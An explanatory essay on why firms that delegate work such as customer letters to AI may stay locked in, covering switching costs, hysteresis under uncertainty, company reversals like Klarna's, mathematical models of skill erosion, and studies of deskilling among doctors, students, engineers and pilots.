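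A small trial inside a single firm can make AI its default. Suppose two identical insurers each send ten kinds of letter, and a person can write any of them for $9. The first kind would cost $9.50 a letter with AI, and each kind already delegated makes the next one 50 cents cheaper because the templates and connections already exist. Looking only at the first kind, neither insurer has a reason to start. But if a curious manager at one of them tries AI on two kinds, the third costs $8.50 and the others even less, so that insurer delegates them too. The other insurer keeps using people.

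In this example, the firm that stayed with people ends up worse off, because its rival pays only $5 for the tenth kind of letter. Path dependence explains why a default persists, but it doesn't by itself show whether the default is bad. If AI made more errors on the later kinds of letter, the firm that stayed with people could end up better off.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this the centre of their objection. They first challenged the keyboard story, noting that August Dvorak was involved in the US Navy study usually cited in favour of his layout, and that a 1956 government test found no advantage in retraining typists. They then separated three degrees of path dependence. In the mildest, the early choice does no harm. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time, but undoing it would now cost more than it would gain. In the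 third, people could do better at a cost worth paying but still don't change. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt that the third is.

If the firm that paid $600,000 for integration chose sensibly on what it knew, its $50,000 loss on the whole project is regrettable but has no remedy. But if clerks who can write its 10,000 delicate letters still work there, giving those letters back to them costs almost nothing and saves $14.50 each, so leaving them with AI is a mistake of the third degree. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect someone to notice a loss of $145,000 a year. But they had markets in mind, where a rival can profit from other people's mistakes. Inside a firm, the cost of a bad letter may fall on a department that has no say in who writes it.

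### Three dollars and thirteen dollars

The cost of going back to people is like a switching cost, but usually much larger. Suppose the firm looks one year ahead and has 100,000 letters to write in that time. People write them for $9 each. Integration costs $600,000, or $6 a letter, so a firm that has not yet integrated should do so only if AI then costs less than $3 a letter, including checks and errors.

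Suppose a firm has integrated AI and let its clerks go. When clerks did the work, it cost $9 a letter, enough to pay about 15 of them $60,000 a year. Finding and training 15 new clerks and restoring the old procedures might cost $400,000, or $4 a letter over one year. Going back to people would then make sense only if AI cost more than $13 a letter.

| Cost of an AI letter | Firm that still uses people | Firm that has integrated AI and let its clerks go |
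|---|---|---|
| Below $3 | Integrates AI | Keeps AI |
| $3 to $9 | Keeps people | Keeps AI, which is cheaper letter by letter |
| $9 to $13 | Keeps people | Keeps AI, although people would be cheaper letter by letter |
| Above $13 | Keeps people | Goes back to people |

When AI costs between $3 and $13 a letter, each firm keeps whichever it already uses, AI or people. Because of this hysteresis, a firm that integrated AI at $2.50 a letter will keep using it if the price later rises to $12, even though people would charge $3 less.

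The $600,000 does not appear in the calculation for going back. The firm stays with AI because going back would require spending a further $400,000, so a manager who keeps AI at $12 is not showing the sunk-cost effect. Most of that $400,000 comes from letting the clerks go, a separate decision from integrating AI. If the clerks had moved to other work in the same building and could return on Monday, the firm would go back to people almost as soon as AI cost more than $9.

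Planning over a longer period narrows the gap, because the one-off costs are spread over more letters. Over three years, ignoring interest, the firm should integrate if AI costs less than $7 per letter and go back to people if it costs more than about $10.33. Managers who have to show results within the year will therefore keep a poor arrangement longer than the firm's owners would like.

The firm could also return only the delicate letters to people, which takes one or two clerks. If hiring them costs a tenth of the $400,000, the firm recovers the money in a little over three months. If even two clerks need a supervisor and a training course, the total is $200,000 and recovery takes about 17 months, so a manager with a one-year budget will leave those letters with AI. High costs of return can therefore lead firms to over-delegate the tasks that suit AI worst.

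### Why uncertainty widens the gap

These thresholds assume that the firm knows what AI will cost. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed that when prices move unpredictably, a firm needs a better price to enter a market than its costs alone would require, and puts up with a worse one before it leaves. The gap between the two prices was significant even when the one-off costs were small. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses this to explain why real firms wait so long to invest and then stay in business for long periods while making losses.

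The reason is that waiting brings information. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes most investments as ones a firm can delay but can't undo. A firm that waits a year may learn that the investment was unnecessary. Dixit and Robert Pindyck later built a textbook around this idea, treating the chance to invest later as an *option* that has value and that a firm gives up when it invests.

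The letters example illustrates this over two years, again without interest. If the cost of an AI letter won't change, integrating pays when that cost is below $6, and going back to people pays when it is above $11. Suppose an AI letter costs $11.50 this year and is equally likely to cost $6.50 or $16.50 next year.

| What the firm does this year | Two-year cost if AI stays at $11.50 | Average two-year cost if it moves by $5 |
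|---|---|---|
| Goes back to people | $2,200,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Keeps AI and decides again next year | $2,300,000 | $2,125,000 |

If the cost of AI is steady, the firm saves $100,000 by going back to people at once. If the cost is uncertain, it saves $75,000 on average by waiting, because it avoids the cost of rehiring if AI falls to $6.50 and can still rehire if AI rises to $16.50. Under uncertainty, going back pays only once AI costs $12, rather than $11. Integrating AI pays only once it costs about $5.33, rather than $6, so a firm that still relies on people also has more reason to wait.

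The original $600,000 matters here because a firm that has gone back to people and then sees the cost of AI fall to $6.50 would have to pay for integration again to benefit. If it could reconnect for free, it would do better to go back to people now, at $11.50, and return to AI if the cost fell. The expense of rebuilding the integration is therefore a sensible reason to hesitate before switching AI off, though from outside the hesitation would look just like reluctance to waste money already spent. This reason is weaker if other departments keep the same connections running.

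*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* adds that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow, and that well-established firms are more likely to leave when changes tend to last. A lasting price rise from a supplier would therefore give a firm more reason to go back to people than a temporary surcharge of the same size. Since most firms expect AI to become cheaper and better, many will treat a bad year as temporary, and they may be right.

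### Locked in, or simply cheaper?

A firm that never goes back to people may not want to. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model a firm that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after allowing for risk. For AI, the risks are unreliable work, breaches of rules and damage to the firm's reputation. Unless a rule requires people to do some of the work, the cheaper option gets the whole task, however small its advantage. The firm may still divide work between tasks, for example by giving routine letters to AI and delicate ones to people.

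In the model, delegation can become permanent without lock-in. If AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, the cost of using people stays the same, and switching costs are negligible, then once it is best to give a task entirely to AI, it remains best. An insurer that has used AI for its letters for ten years may have had good reason to choose it each year.

Banerjee and colleagues spread the fixed cost of AI over all the times the firm uses the system and count a share in each comparison. That is right for a firm deciding whether to buy. If a firm that has already paid did the same, it would repeat the accounting mistake of charging departments $9.50 for an AI letter.

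Researchers can distinguish lock-in from low cost only by looking at a firm whose AI has become worse value than people. A firm with no switching costs goes back to people as soon as AI costs more than $9 a letter, while a firm that would have to rehire waits until AI costs $13. Below $9 both firms keep using AI, and AI probably costs less than that for most routine letters today.

### Firms that brought people back

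The payments company Klarna is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to work from home at flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human.

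AI was doing more of Klarna's work after the reversal than before it, although news reports often describe the reversal as Klarna abandoning AI. By November 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna brought people back for the conversations where quality mattered most, but it had never stopped using human agents, many of whom worked for outside contractors. A contractor can supply trained people faster than a firm can hire them, which keeps the cost of going back to people low.

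Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster and more completely. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it credited with reducing calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer calls. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors, and let the 45 workers keep their jobs.

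The bank misjudged how well AI did the work, and this came to light because a union had a reason to check. When clerks leave one at a time and aren't replaced, they have nobody to challenge the figures for them. The bank also reversed its decision within weeks, before it had to hire anyone, so going back to people cost it almost nothing.

In June 2024 McDonald's decided to end a test in which an IBM system took drive-through orders at more than 100 American restaurants. Each restaurant still had staff who knew how to take an order.

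These cases show that firms can go back to human staff while the people they need are still available. They are much weaker evidence about a firm that has done without its clerks for three years. Neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank has published what its return cost, and the public cases are a biased sample, because a company that finds returning too expensive has no reversal to announce. If returning gets harder with time, partly because the remaining staff lose practice, early reversals will make it look easier than it is for firms that try later.

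A firm could measure its cost of going back to people. Once a year, the insurer could have people write one kind of letter for a month and record how long they take to reach the old standard, what the training costs and how many letters go wrong in the meantime. If the cost rises from $10,000 one year to $25,000 the next, the threshold for going back is rising too, and the insurer can decide whether to stop the rise before it needs the clerks.

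## How lost skill raises the cost of going back

If the insurer's yearly test costs more each time, a likely reason is that its clerks are out of practice. After three years on other work, they may write slowly and misremember the policies.

Suppose a clerk at full skill writes a letter for $9 and an AI letter costs $9.50. She still gives AI some of her letters to meet a usage target. With less practice, her speed falls by a fifth, which raises the cost of a letter she writes herself to $11.25. AI is now $1.75 cheaper, although its price and quality haven't changed. So she gives it more letters and practises even less.

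*Skill erosion* is the loss of ability from no longer practising a task. Several 2026 papers model this loop mathematically. They assume that skills erode, and the next section covers how much erosion researchers have measured.

### Copying colleagues who do better

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) imagines a large group of people who do the same kind of work. Someone who works by hand earns an amount equal to her skill, *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. Someone who uses AI earns *b*, whatever her skill. If AI's work is worth more than an expert's, *b* is above 1.

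Skill rises towards 1 while a person works by hand and decays towards 0 while she uses AI. In the main case, it moves about a fifth of the remaining distance between one decision about whether to use AI and the next. If people reconsider once a week, as in Lambiotte's illustration, an expert who turns to AI has a skill of 0.82 after one week and 0.37 after five.

Each time a person reconsiders, she looks at one randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, she copies him with a probability of

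½ + 0.4 × (his earnings − her earnings)

A worker has a 60% chance of copying a colleague who earns 0.25 more than she does, and a 40% chance of copying one who earns 0.25 less. She bases this choice on the colleague's earnings, without considering what she would earn by working the same way. If she has relied on AI for a year and copies an expert who works by hand, she starts with almost no skill and earns almost nothing.

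The share of people using AI then grows when *b* is higher than the average skill of those who still work by hand, and shrinks when it is lower. In a group of experts, everyone who works by hand earns 1. If one of them tries AI, others follow only if *b* is above 1. Skill erosion does not change this threshold, because the experts have not lost any skill yet.

Lost skill makes a large difference in a group where everyone uses AI. Suppose *b* is 0.6 and one person goes back to working by hand. She needs about four and a half weeks of practice to earn 0.6 again. But every colleague she compares herself with uses AI and at first earns more than she does, so on average she gives up after about a week and a half. By Lambiotte's formulas, her skill averages 0.26 over that time, and she persuades an average of only 0.57 colleagues to join her. They also start with no skill, so the return to manual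 work dies out.

The return spreads only if each returner persuades more than one colleague on average. Lambiotte proves that this happens when a returner's average skill while holding out is higher than *b*, which in the main case requires *b* to be below 0.32. In simulations with 10,000 AI users and 20 returners, the returners' chance of winning over the group fell to zero as *b* rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

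When the value of AI is between 0.32 and 1, a group that uses AI keeps using it, and a group that works without it continues to do so. At 0.6, for example, a group of experts doesn't use AI, while a group that depends on it keeps using it and earns 40% less than the experts. Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1.

The speed of relearning sets the lower threshold. If people regain skill twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so they return to doing the work themselves at a higher value of AI. The speed of erosion doesn't affect this threshold, because people who have relied on AI for long enough have lost their skill either way. But faster erosion makes a mixed group tip into full dependence more easily. When *b* is 0.6 and skills have settled, the group tips once about 71% of its members use AI if skill erodes at half the main rate, but once about 48% do if it erodes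 at twice the main rate. Refresher courses for clerks who take letters back should therefore make returning easier, while work that keeps AI users in practice should make them less likely to get stuck.

The group in the model has no manager, but a firm could order its clerks to write by hand and forbid them to give up. At a *b* of 0.6, their skill would reach 0.63 after five weeks, and they would be ahead of AI. On these numbers, the firm would lose a little over a week of an expert's output per clerk and recover the loss about eleven weeks after the order. People in the model stay dependent because each reacts to this week's results. A firm that plans three months ahead would not be stuck, unless relearning took years.

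### Four cheap months

An introductory price raises *b* for a while. To test whether a temporary rise can have permanent effects, Lambiotte has people choose at random in 2% of decisions, so that at any time a few people use AI and a few work by hand. This narrows the range of *b* in which both states can last from 0.32–1 to 0.48–0.82.

The simulation starts with most people working by hand and a *b* of 0.6. It then raises *b* to 1.2 and later returns it to 0.6. If *b* stays high for 15 weeks, assuming people reconsider weekly, the group always goes back to working by hand. If it stays high for 16 weeks, most people still use AI long afterwards in 30% of the runs, and at 17 weeks they do in every run. They keep using AI, although it is worth no more than before, because they have lost the skill they would need to compete with it.

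The critical length is 37 weeks if skill erodes at a quarter of the main rate and 11 weeks if it erodes at four times the main rate. Lambiotte did not take any of these rates from data, so "four months" is only an example. A short trial at a low price should still do little lasting harm, and a firm should have more time to experiment safely with skills that fade slowly.

### Why average skill is a poor guide

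Suppose two firms each have 1,000 clerks, of whom 700 use AI and 300 write by hand. In both firms 600 clerks are experts with a skill of 1 and the rest have a skill of 0, so average skill is 0.6. AI is worth 0.6 to each firm. The firms differ only in how the experts are split between the clerks who use AI and those who write by hand.

| | Experts among the 300 who write by hand | Experts among the 700 who use AI | Final state in the model |
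|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 300 | 300 | Everyone writes by hand |
| Second firm | 150 | 450 | Everyone uses AI |

Clerks can only see the skill that their colleagues are using. In the first firm, those who write by hand earn 1 on average, so AI users copy them. In the second, they earn 0.5, which makes AI look better. The second firm has 450 experts among its AI users, but nobody sees how good they are, and their skill fades. Lambiotte estimates that in a group like this one, skill held by someone who works by hand affects the outcome about three times as much as the same skill held by an AI user.

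In simulated groups where 70% of people start out using AI, the best prediction from average skill alone was right in 86% of runs. Predictions that used the separate averages for AI users and people who work by hand, and how much skill varies among those who work by hand, were right in 97%. An insurer that tests all its clerks once a year and reports only the average could therefore miss that the clerks who still write letters by themselves are its weakest writers.

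### One clerk and her own results

People can also drift into dependence without copying anyone. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who does many similar tasks and compares her own results with AI's. Her skill is *s*, the share of tasks she delegates is *d*, and AI's skill is *a*, all between 0 and 1. Two equations describe how they change:

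change in *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ds*]

change in *d* = κ*d*(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first equation, (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*) is what she learns from the tasks she keeps, and she learns more when she has more left to learn. The term Δ*ds* is what she forgets by giving tasks away, where Δ is the strength of the decay. In the second equation, (1 − *s*)² measures how far her work falls short of perfect, and (1 − *a*)² measures how far AI's does. She delegates more when AI's work is better than hers and less when it is worse, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

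If a worker's employer fixes the share of tasks she delegates, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started, because changes in her skill don't affect how much she delegates. With a decay of 2, it settles at 0.67 if she delegates 20% of her tasks and at 0.33 if she delegates half.

When she chooses the share herself, the two stable end states are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. Between them is a third point where nothing changes. If AI's skill is 0.5 and the decay is 2, this point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of one third. Learning and forgetting cancel out, since ⅔ × ½ equals 2 × ⅓ × ½, and she has no reason to change how much she delegates because she is exactly as good as AI.

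Mathematicians call such a point a *saddle*. It is like the top of a mountain pass, where a ball can rest but rolls into one valley or the other if nudged. Two clerks with a skill of 0.5 who delegate 30% and 40% of their letters are on different sides of the pass. The first learns slightly more than she forgets, so she pulls ahead of AI and takes letters back. The second forgets slightly more than she learns, so she falls behind AI and delegates still more. After a few years, their habits are very different.

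A line through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. The line rises with skill, so a beginner can become dependent by delegating a small share of her work, while an expert would have to delegate much more.

### Why better AI can leave people less able

Huang and Vishnoi prove that the dividing line moves down as AI's skill rises, which enlarges the region from which workers lose all their skill. With a decay of 2, a clerk with a skill of 0.8 who delegates 20% of her letters forgets more than she learns at first, however good AI is. If AI's skill is 0.5, she notices that her own letters are better, delegates less and recovers. If AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation share of 11%, and her 20% is above it. As soon as her skill falls, AI is better than she is, so she delegates more.

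Overrating AI affects her choices the same way better AI would. If she believes its skill is 0.8 when it is 0.5, she becomes as dependent on it as if it were 0.8, but gets the lower-quality letters that a skill of 0.5 produces. She could make this mistake if the AI does well on tests but worse on real work.

Someone who starts out worse than AI gets better results at first if she uses it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that her results eventually become worse than if she had never had AI, and that this happens no later than when she would have overtaken AI by practising alone. She recovers in the long run if she started on the good side of the line. Better AI delays the point at which her results become worse, so a firm that compares output before and after it adopts AI may see only gains for years.

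This proof assumes that anyone who practises long enough reaches perfect skill and that AI never does. If AI already does a task better than the best people, delegating all of it does not lower the quality of the firm's work. The loss of skill then matters only if the firm needs people to check the work or take it over.

### How quickly does lost skill come back?

The models differ most on relearning. Lambiotte assumes that people regain skill fastest when they have none. Huang and Vishnoi assume that learning also requires some existing skill, so someone working alone gains skill about 15 times as fast at a skill of 0.33 as at 0.01. In their model, a person who has lost all her skill stays dependent on AI as long as it has any skill at all. Lambiotte's assumption seems more accurate for clerks who wrote letters for ten years and then stopped. Huang and Vishnoi's may suit a trainee who never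 learned, or a department that no longer has anyone who can teach.

Two other models also assume that skill is hard to rebuild from a low level. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models a broader ability, that of a person or firm to diagnose and solve unfamiliar problems. People maintain this capacity by exploring, such as by testing alternatives and finding their own mistakes, and AI that supplies finished answers leaves them less to explore. In the paper's example, capacity settles at 0.95 of its maximum without AI and at 0.71 when AI use is at half its possible intensity. Once intensity reaches about 0.58, capacity can no longer settle at a high level and falls towards zero.

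If the firm then stops using AI, its capacity recovers on its own only if it is still above a threshold. In this example the threshold is low, at about 5% of the maximum, so a firm that reacts in time can still recover. Below it, the firm has to rebuild capacity directly, through training or apprenticeships. Battu says this trap depends on the assumption that rebuilding gets easier the more capacity is left. If rebuilding were relatively easiest from a low level, recovery would be smooth.

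Battu also shows that people can use more AI than is good for everyone, because they gain from today's output and bear only part of the later loss. The result reverses if AI leads people to explore more, for instance by giving them several competing explanations to test before it gives an answer. Lambiotte similarly finds that AI tools that work better for skilled users give people a reason to keep their skill, and that the range in which a group can get stuck shrinks.

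Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulate how people's skill changes as AI approaches expert human performance. People keep most of their skill while AI is below 0.8 of expert level, then lose it abruptly. Skill settles at 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85 and at 0.16 when it reaches 0.90.

They also simulate a rule that people must do 20% of their tasks, or one day a week, without AI. The abstract says this "preserves 92% more capability", but when AI is at 0.9 of expert level, the rule only raises skill from 0.159 to 0.305, less than a third of full skill. Keeping just over half takes two days a week without AI. The result also depends heavily on the model. If people delegate a fixed 80% of their tasks, Huang and Vishnoi's formula gives them a skill of 0.11 when the decay is 2 and 0.33 when it is 0.5. This evidence doesn't justify an employer adopting one day a week as a rule.

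### Originality and competition

In the models described so far, the value of AI's work doesn't depend on how many people use it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that grows with the number of AI users, because their work becomes more alike. The group can then get stuck on AI only if lost skill makes working by hand less attractive by more than the penalty makes using AI less attractive. An advertising agency might face a large penalty, but an insurer probably doesn't, since customers rarely mind if their claims letters resemble each other.

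Frigerio and colleagues also show that a group goes back to working by hand more readily when each person has her own skill. If everyone had the group's average skill, the group would adopt AI when its value rose above 0.92 and go back only when it fell below 0.33. When skill belongs to individuals and changes about as fast as they switch between the two ways of working, the group adopts AI above 0.96 and goes back below 0.79. The people who work by hand stay in practice, so they remain worth copying even when average skill is low. But the group also splits into experts and people who can do little without AI. A firm that lets its clerks specialise would be less likely to get stuck with AI, but it would depend more on a few of them.

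More varied AI output reduces the penalty, which makes going back harder. In one example, it lowers the group's threshold for going back from 0.79 to 0.65.

Competition can push people towards careless delegation even if they haven't lost any skill. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two clerks compete for a bonus. If both check AI's letters, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one checks, she gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each clerk does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and both get 2 points instead of 3. Hila calls the large-scale result "delegation lock-in", in which careful users stop checking because they can't keep up with everyone else.

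The dilemma disappears if the employer changes the points, for example by deducting the cost of errors that a check would have caught. Hila's argument is conceptual, without data. Whether clerks face these incentives depends on how their firm pays and promotes them, which the firm can check in its own records.

### What the models leave out

All these papers assume that handing work to AI weakens the skill needed to do it, and none fits its model to data from firms. Lambiotte, Battu, and Huang and Vishnoi all present their numbers as illustrations. Park and colleagues use school maths scores from 15 countries, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and four studies of skill loss. They choose a separate rate of forgetting to match the single result of each study, so the model was almost certain to fit. They describe their threshold as a "model-derived hypothesis".

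A firm can also return to doing the work itself by hiring people who never stopped practising, an option most of the models leave out. The $400,000 that the firm with 100,000 letters would need to replace its clerks is the price of doing this. That price would rise if other insurers had also delegated their letters, because there would be fewer practised clerks to hire. Skill loss is therefore more dangerous when a whole occupation delegates than when one firm does.

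### Adding the price of integration

In Lambiotte's model, people can start using AI for free, but a firm has to pay for integration first. Suppose integration costs 0.2 per clerk per week, where 1 is an expert's weekly output and the cost is spread over the time the firm plans to use the system. While its clerks are still experts, the firm should integrate only if AI's work is worth more than 1.2.

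Once the firm has paid, the cost is sunk and the system is connected. As before, the clerks compare *b* with what their colleagues earn by hand, and they return to manual work when *b* falls below 0.32.

| What the model includes | The group starts using AI when *b* is above | The group goes back when *b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cost | 1 | 1 |
| Integration cost only | 1.2 | 1 |
| Skill erosion only | 1 | 0.32 |
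| Both | 1.2 | 0.32 |

The integration cost moves only the first threshold, making the firm slower to start using AI. Lost skill then makes the clerks slower to stop using it. In this example, skill erosion accounts for 0.68 of the gap between the two thresholds and the investment for 0.2. A firm that still uses AI at a *b* of 0.6 would do so even if integration had been free.

Integration can still cause the dependence indirectly. It may raise *b* above 1 in the first place, and it lets AI do whole letters, which gives clerks less practice.

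The second threshold changes if people who go back to working by hand must pay a fee to reconnect. The example of uncertain prices showed that such a fee makes a firm that plans ahead go back later. Among people who copy each other, the fee has the opposite effect. Someone who has returned to manual work is more reluctant to reconnect, so she holds out longer, regains more skill and persuades more colleagues. If the fee lowers AI's appeal to her by 0.2 each time she reconsiders, Lambiotte's formulas put the threshold for going back at about 0.45 instead of 0.32.

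## Keeping the skills needed to oversee AI

These models assume that unused skills fade. Researchers have tested this assumption on doctors, pilots, programmers and students, and the results depend on which ability they measure.

An insurance clerk who oversees AI's letters has to be able to write a letter herself, notice when AI's letter is wrong, and take over a case that AI has mishandled. She may be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a good writer who skims the drafts will miss errors, and someone who easily spots a misread clause may struggle to write a tactful apology. Taking over a case also requires understanding what has already happened. If AI has sent the customer four messages and promised a refund that the policy doesn't cover, she has to work out where the exchange went wrong before she can fix it.

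### Why automation removes the practice it depends on

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how this problem arises in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. He also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but he learned how the plant behaves by running it himself, which he no longer does.

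An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again when changing a plant's output, where a practised one would need only a few smooth steps. He also can't tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own corrections. He takes over only after something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than usual.

Watching is hard too, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the plant installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

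A clerk checking draft letters has more time than a pilot to deal with a problem, since she can put a difficult case aside for an hour and look up the policy. Her knowledge and attention could still decline, because she may approve dozens of good drafts before she sees a bad one.

Bainbridge also criticises assigning people and machines the tasks each does best, because this ignores how people keep their skills. The insurer's rule for when delegation is worthwhile has the same gap. It includes the cost of producing, checking and correcting a letter, but not how writing it would help the clerk keep the skills to check later ones.

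### Doing the work without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, the centres used the software on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

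Before doctors had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. That is a drop of 6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could treat more people from the waiting list, and they did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier and more tired. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how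 long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could affect how many growths they found. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier rates had been partly due to luck.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The numbers support him, because the doctors kept practising without AI. They did 648 colonoscopies without it in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. If AI caused the fall, it more likely reduced their effort on days without it than their ability.

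*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since run a larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026). Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it.

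After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, neither group was reliably better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate but not a smaller one. The estimate for the less experienced doctors is rougher because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Short experiments with online volunteers have found a much quicker effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of problems and let a randomly chosen group use a chatbot that gave the answers on request. They then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

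| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened both groups with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

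The harm was concentrated among people who asked the chatbot for answers. In the second experiment, 61% of people with the chatbot said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect motivation, although the groups had done about equally well on the earlier test.

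The gap between the two groups reflects missed practice and a greater tendency to give up, since fifteen minutes with a chatbot can't make people forget school arithmetic. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the gap would last until the next day.

Results with AI can also hide how well someone would do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did later without it. A manager who judges a clerk by letters written with AI could likewise overestimate how well the clerk writes alone.

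Using AI can also leave people better at a task. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the group was still 3.9 points ahead. The gain lasted for students who had used AI to explain things but faded for those who had it write for them. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

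*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments on AI and learning, and finds that people tend to learn more when they do more of the thinking themselves. In one trial with about 1,000 school students, those who practised maths with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday use. Across millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, students spent less time on the maths problems that AI could solve, and learned less, after ChatGPT appeared.

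All these studies measure how well people do a task without AI. An overseer also has to find mistakes in AI's work, which is a different task.

### Finding mistakes

In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write two features using a programming library they didn't know. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code, and the others worked by hand. On a quiz a few minutes later, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, which people have to do when they review AI's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

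The researchers also used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they worked. According to Anthropic, which ran the study, the 12 who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged under 40% on the quiz. Another 12, who used it for explanations or to check their understanding, averaged 65% or more. The people who worked by hand ran into more errors, and the researchers think they learned to debug by fixing them.

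These engineers were learning something new, so the experiment shows AI hindering the learning of a skill rather than eroding an existing one. Research on airline pilots is better evidence about people who once had the skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time, in a simulator. The researchers secretly turned off the system that warns of faulty instruments, and then made instruments fail.

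The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they often handled it badly. When one altimeter lagged, 5 of the 16 didn't compare it with the others, and all 5 strayed from their assigned altitude. Only 9 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots triggered a stall warning, and 8 of them did so at least four times.

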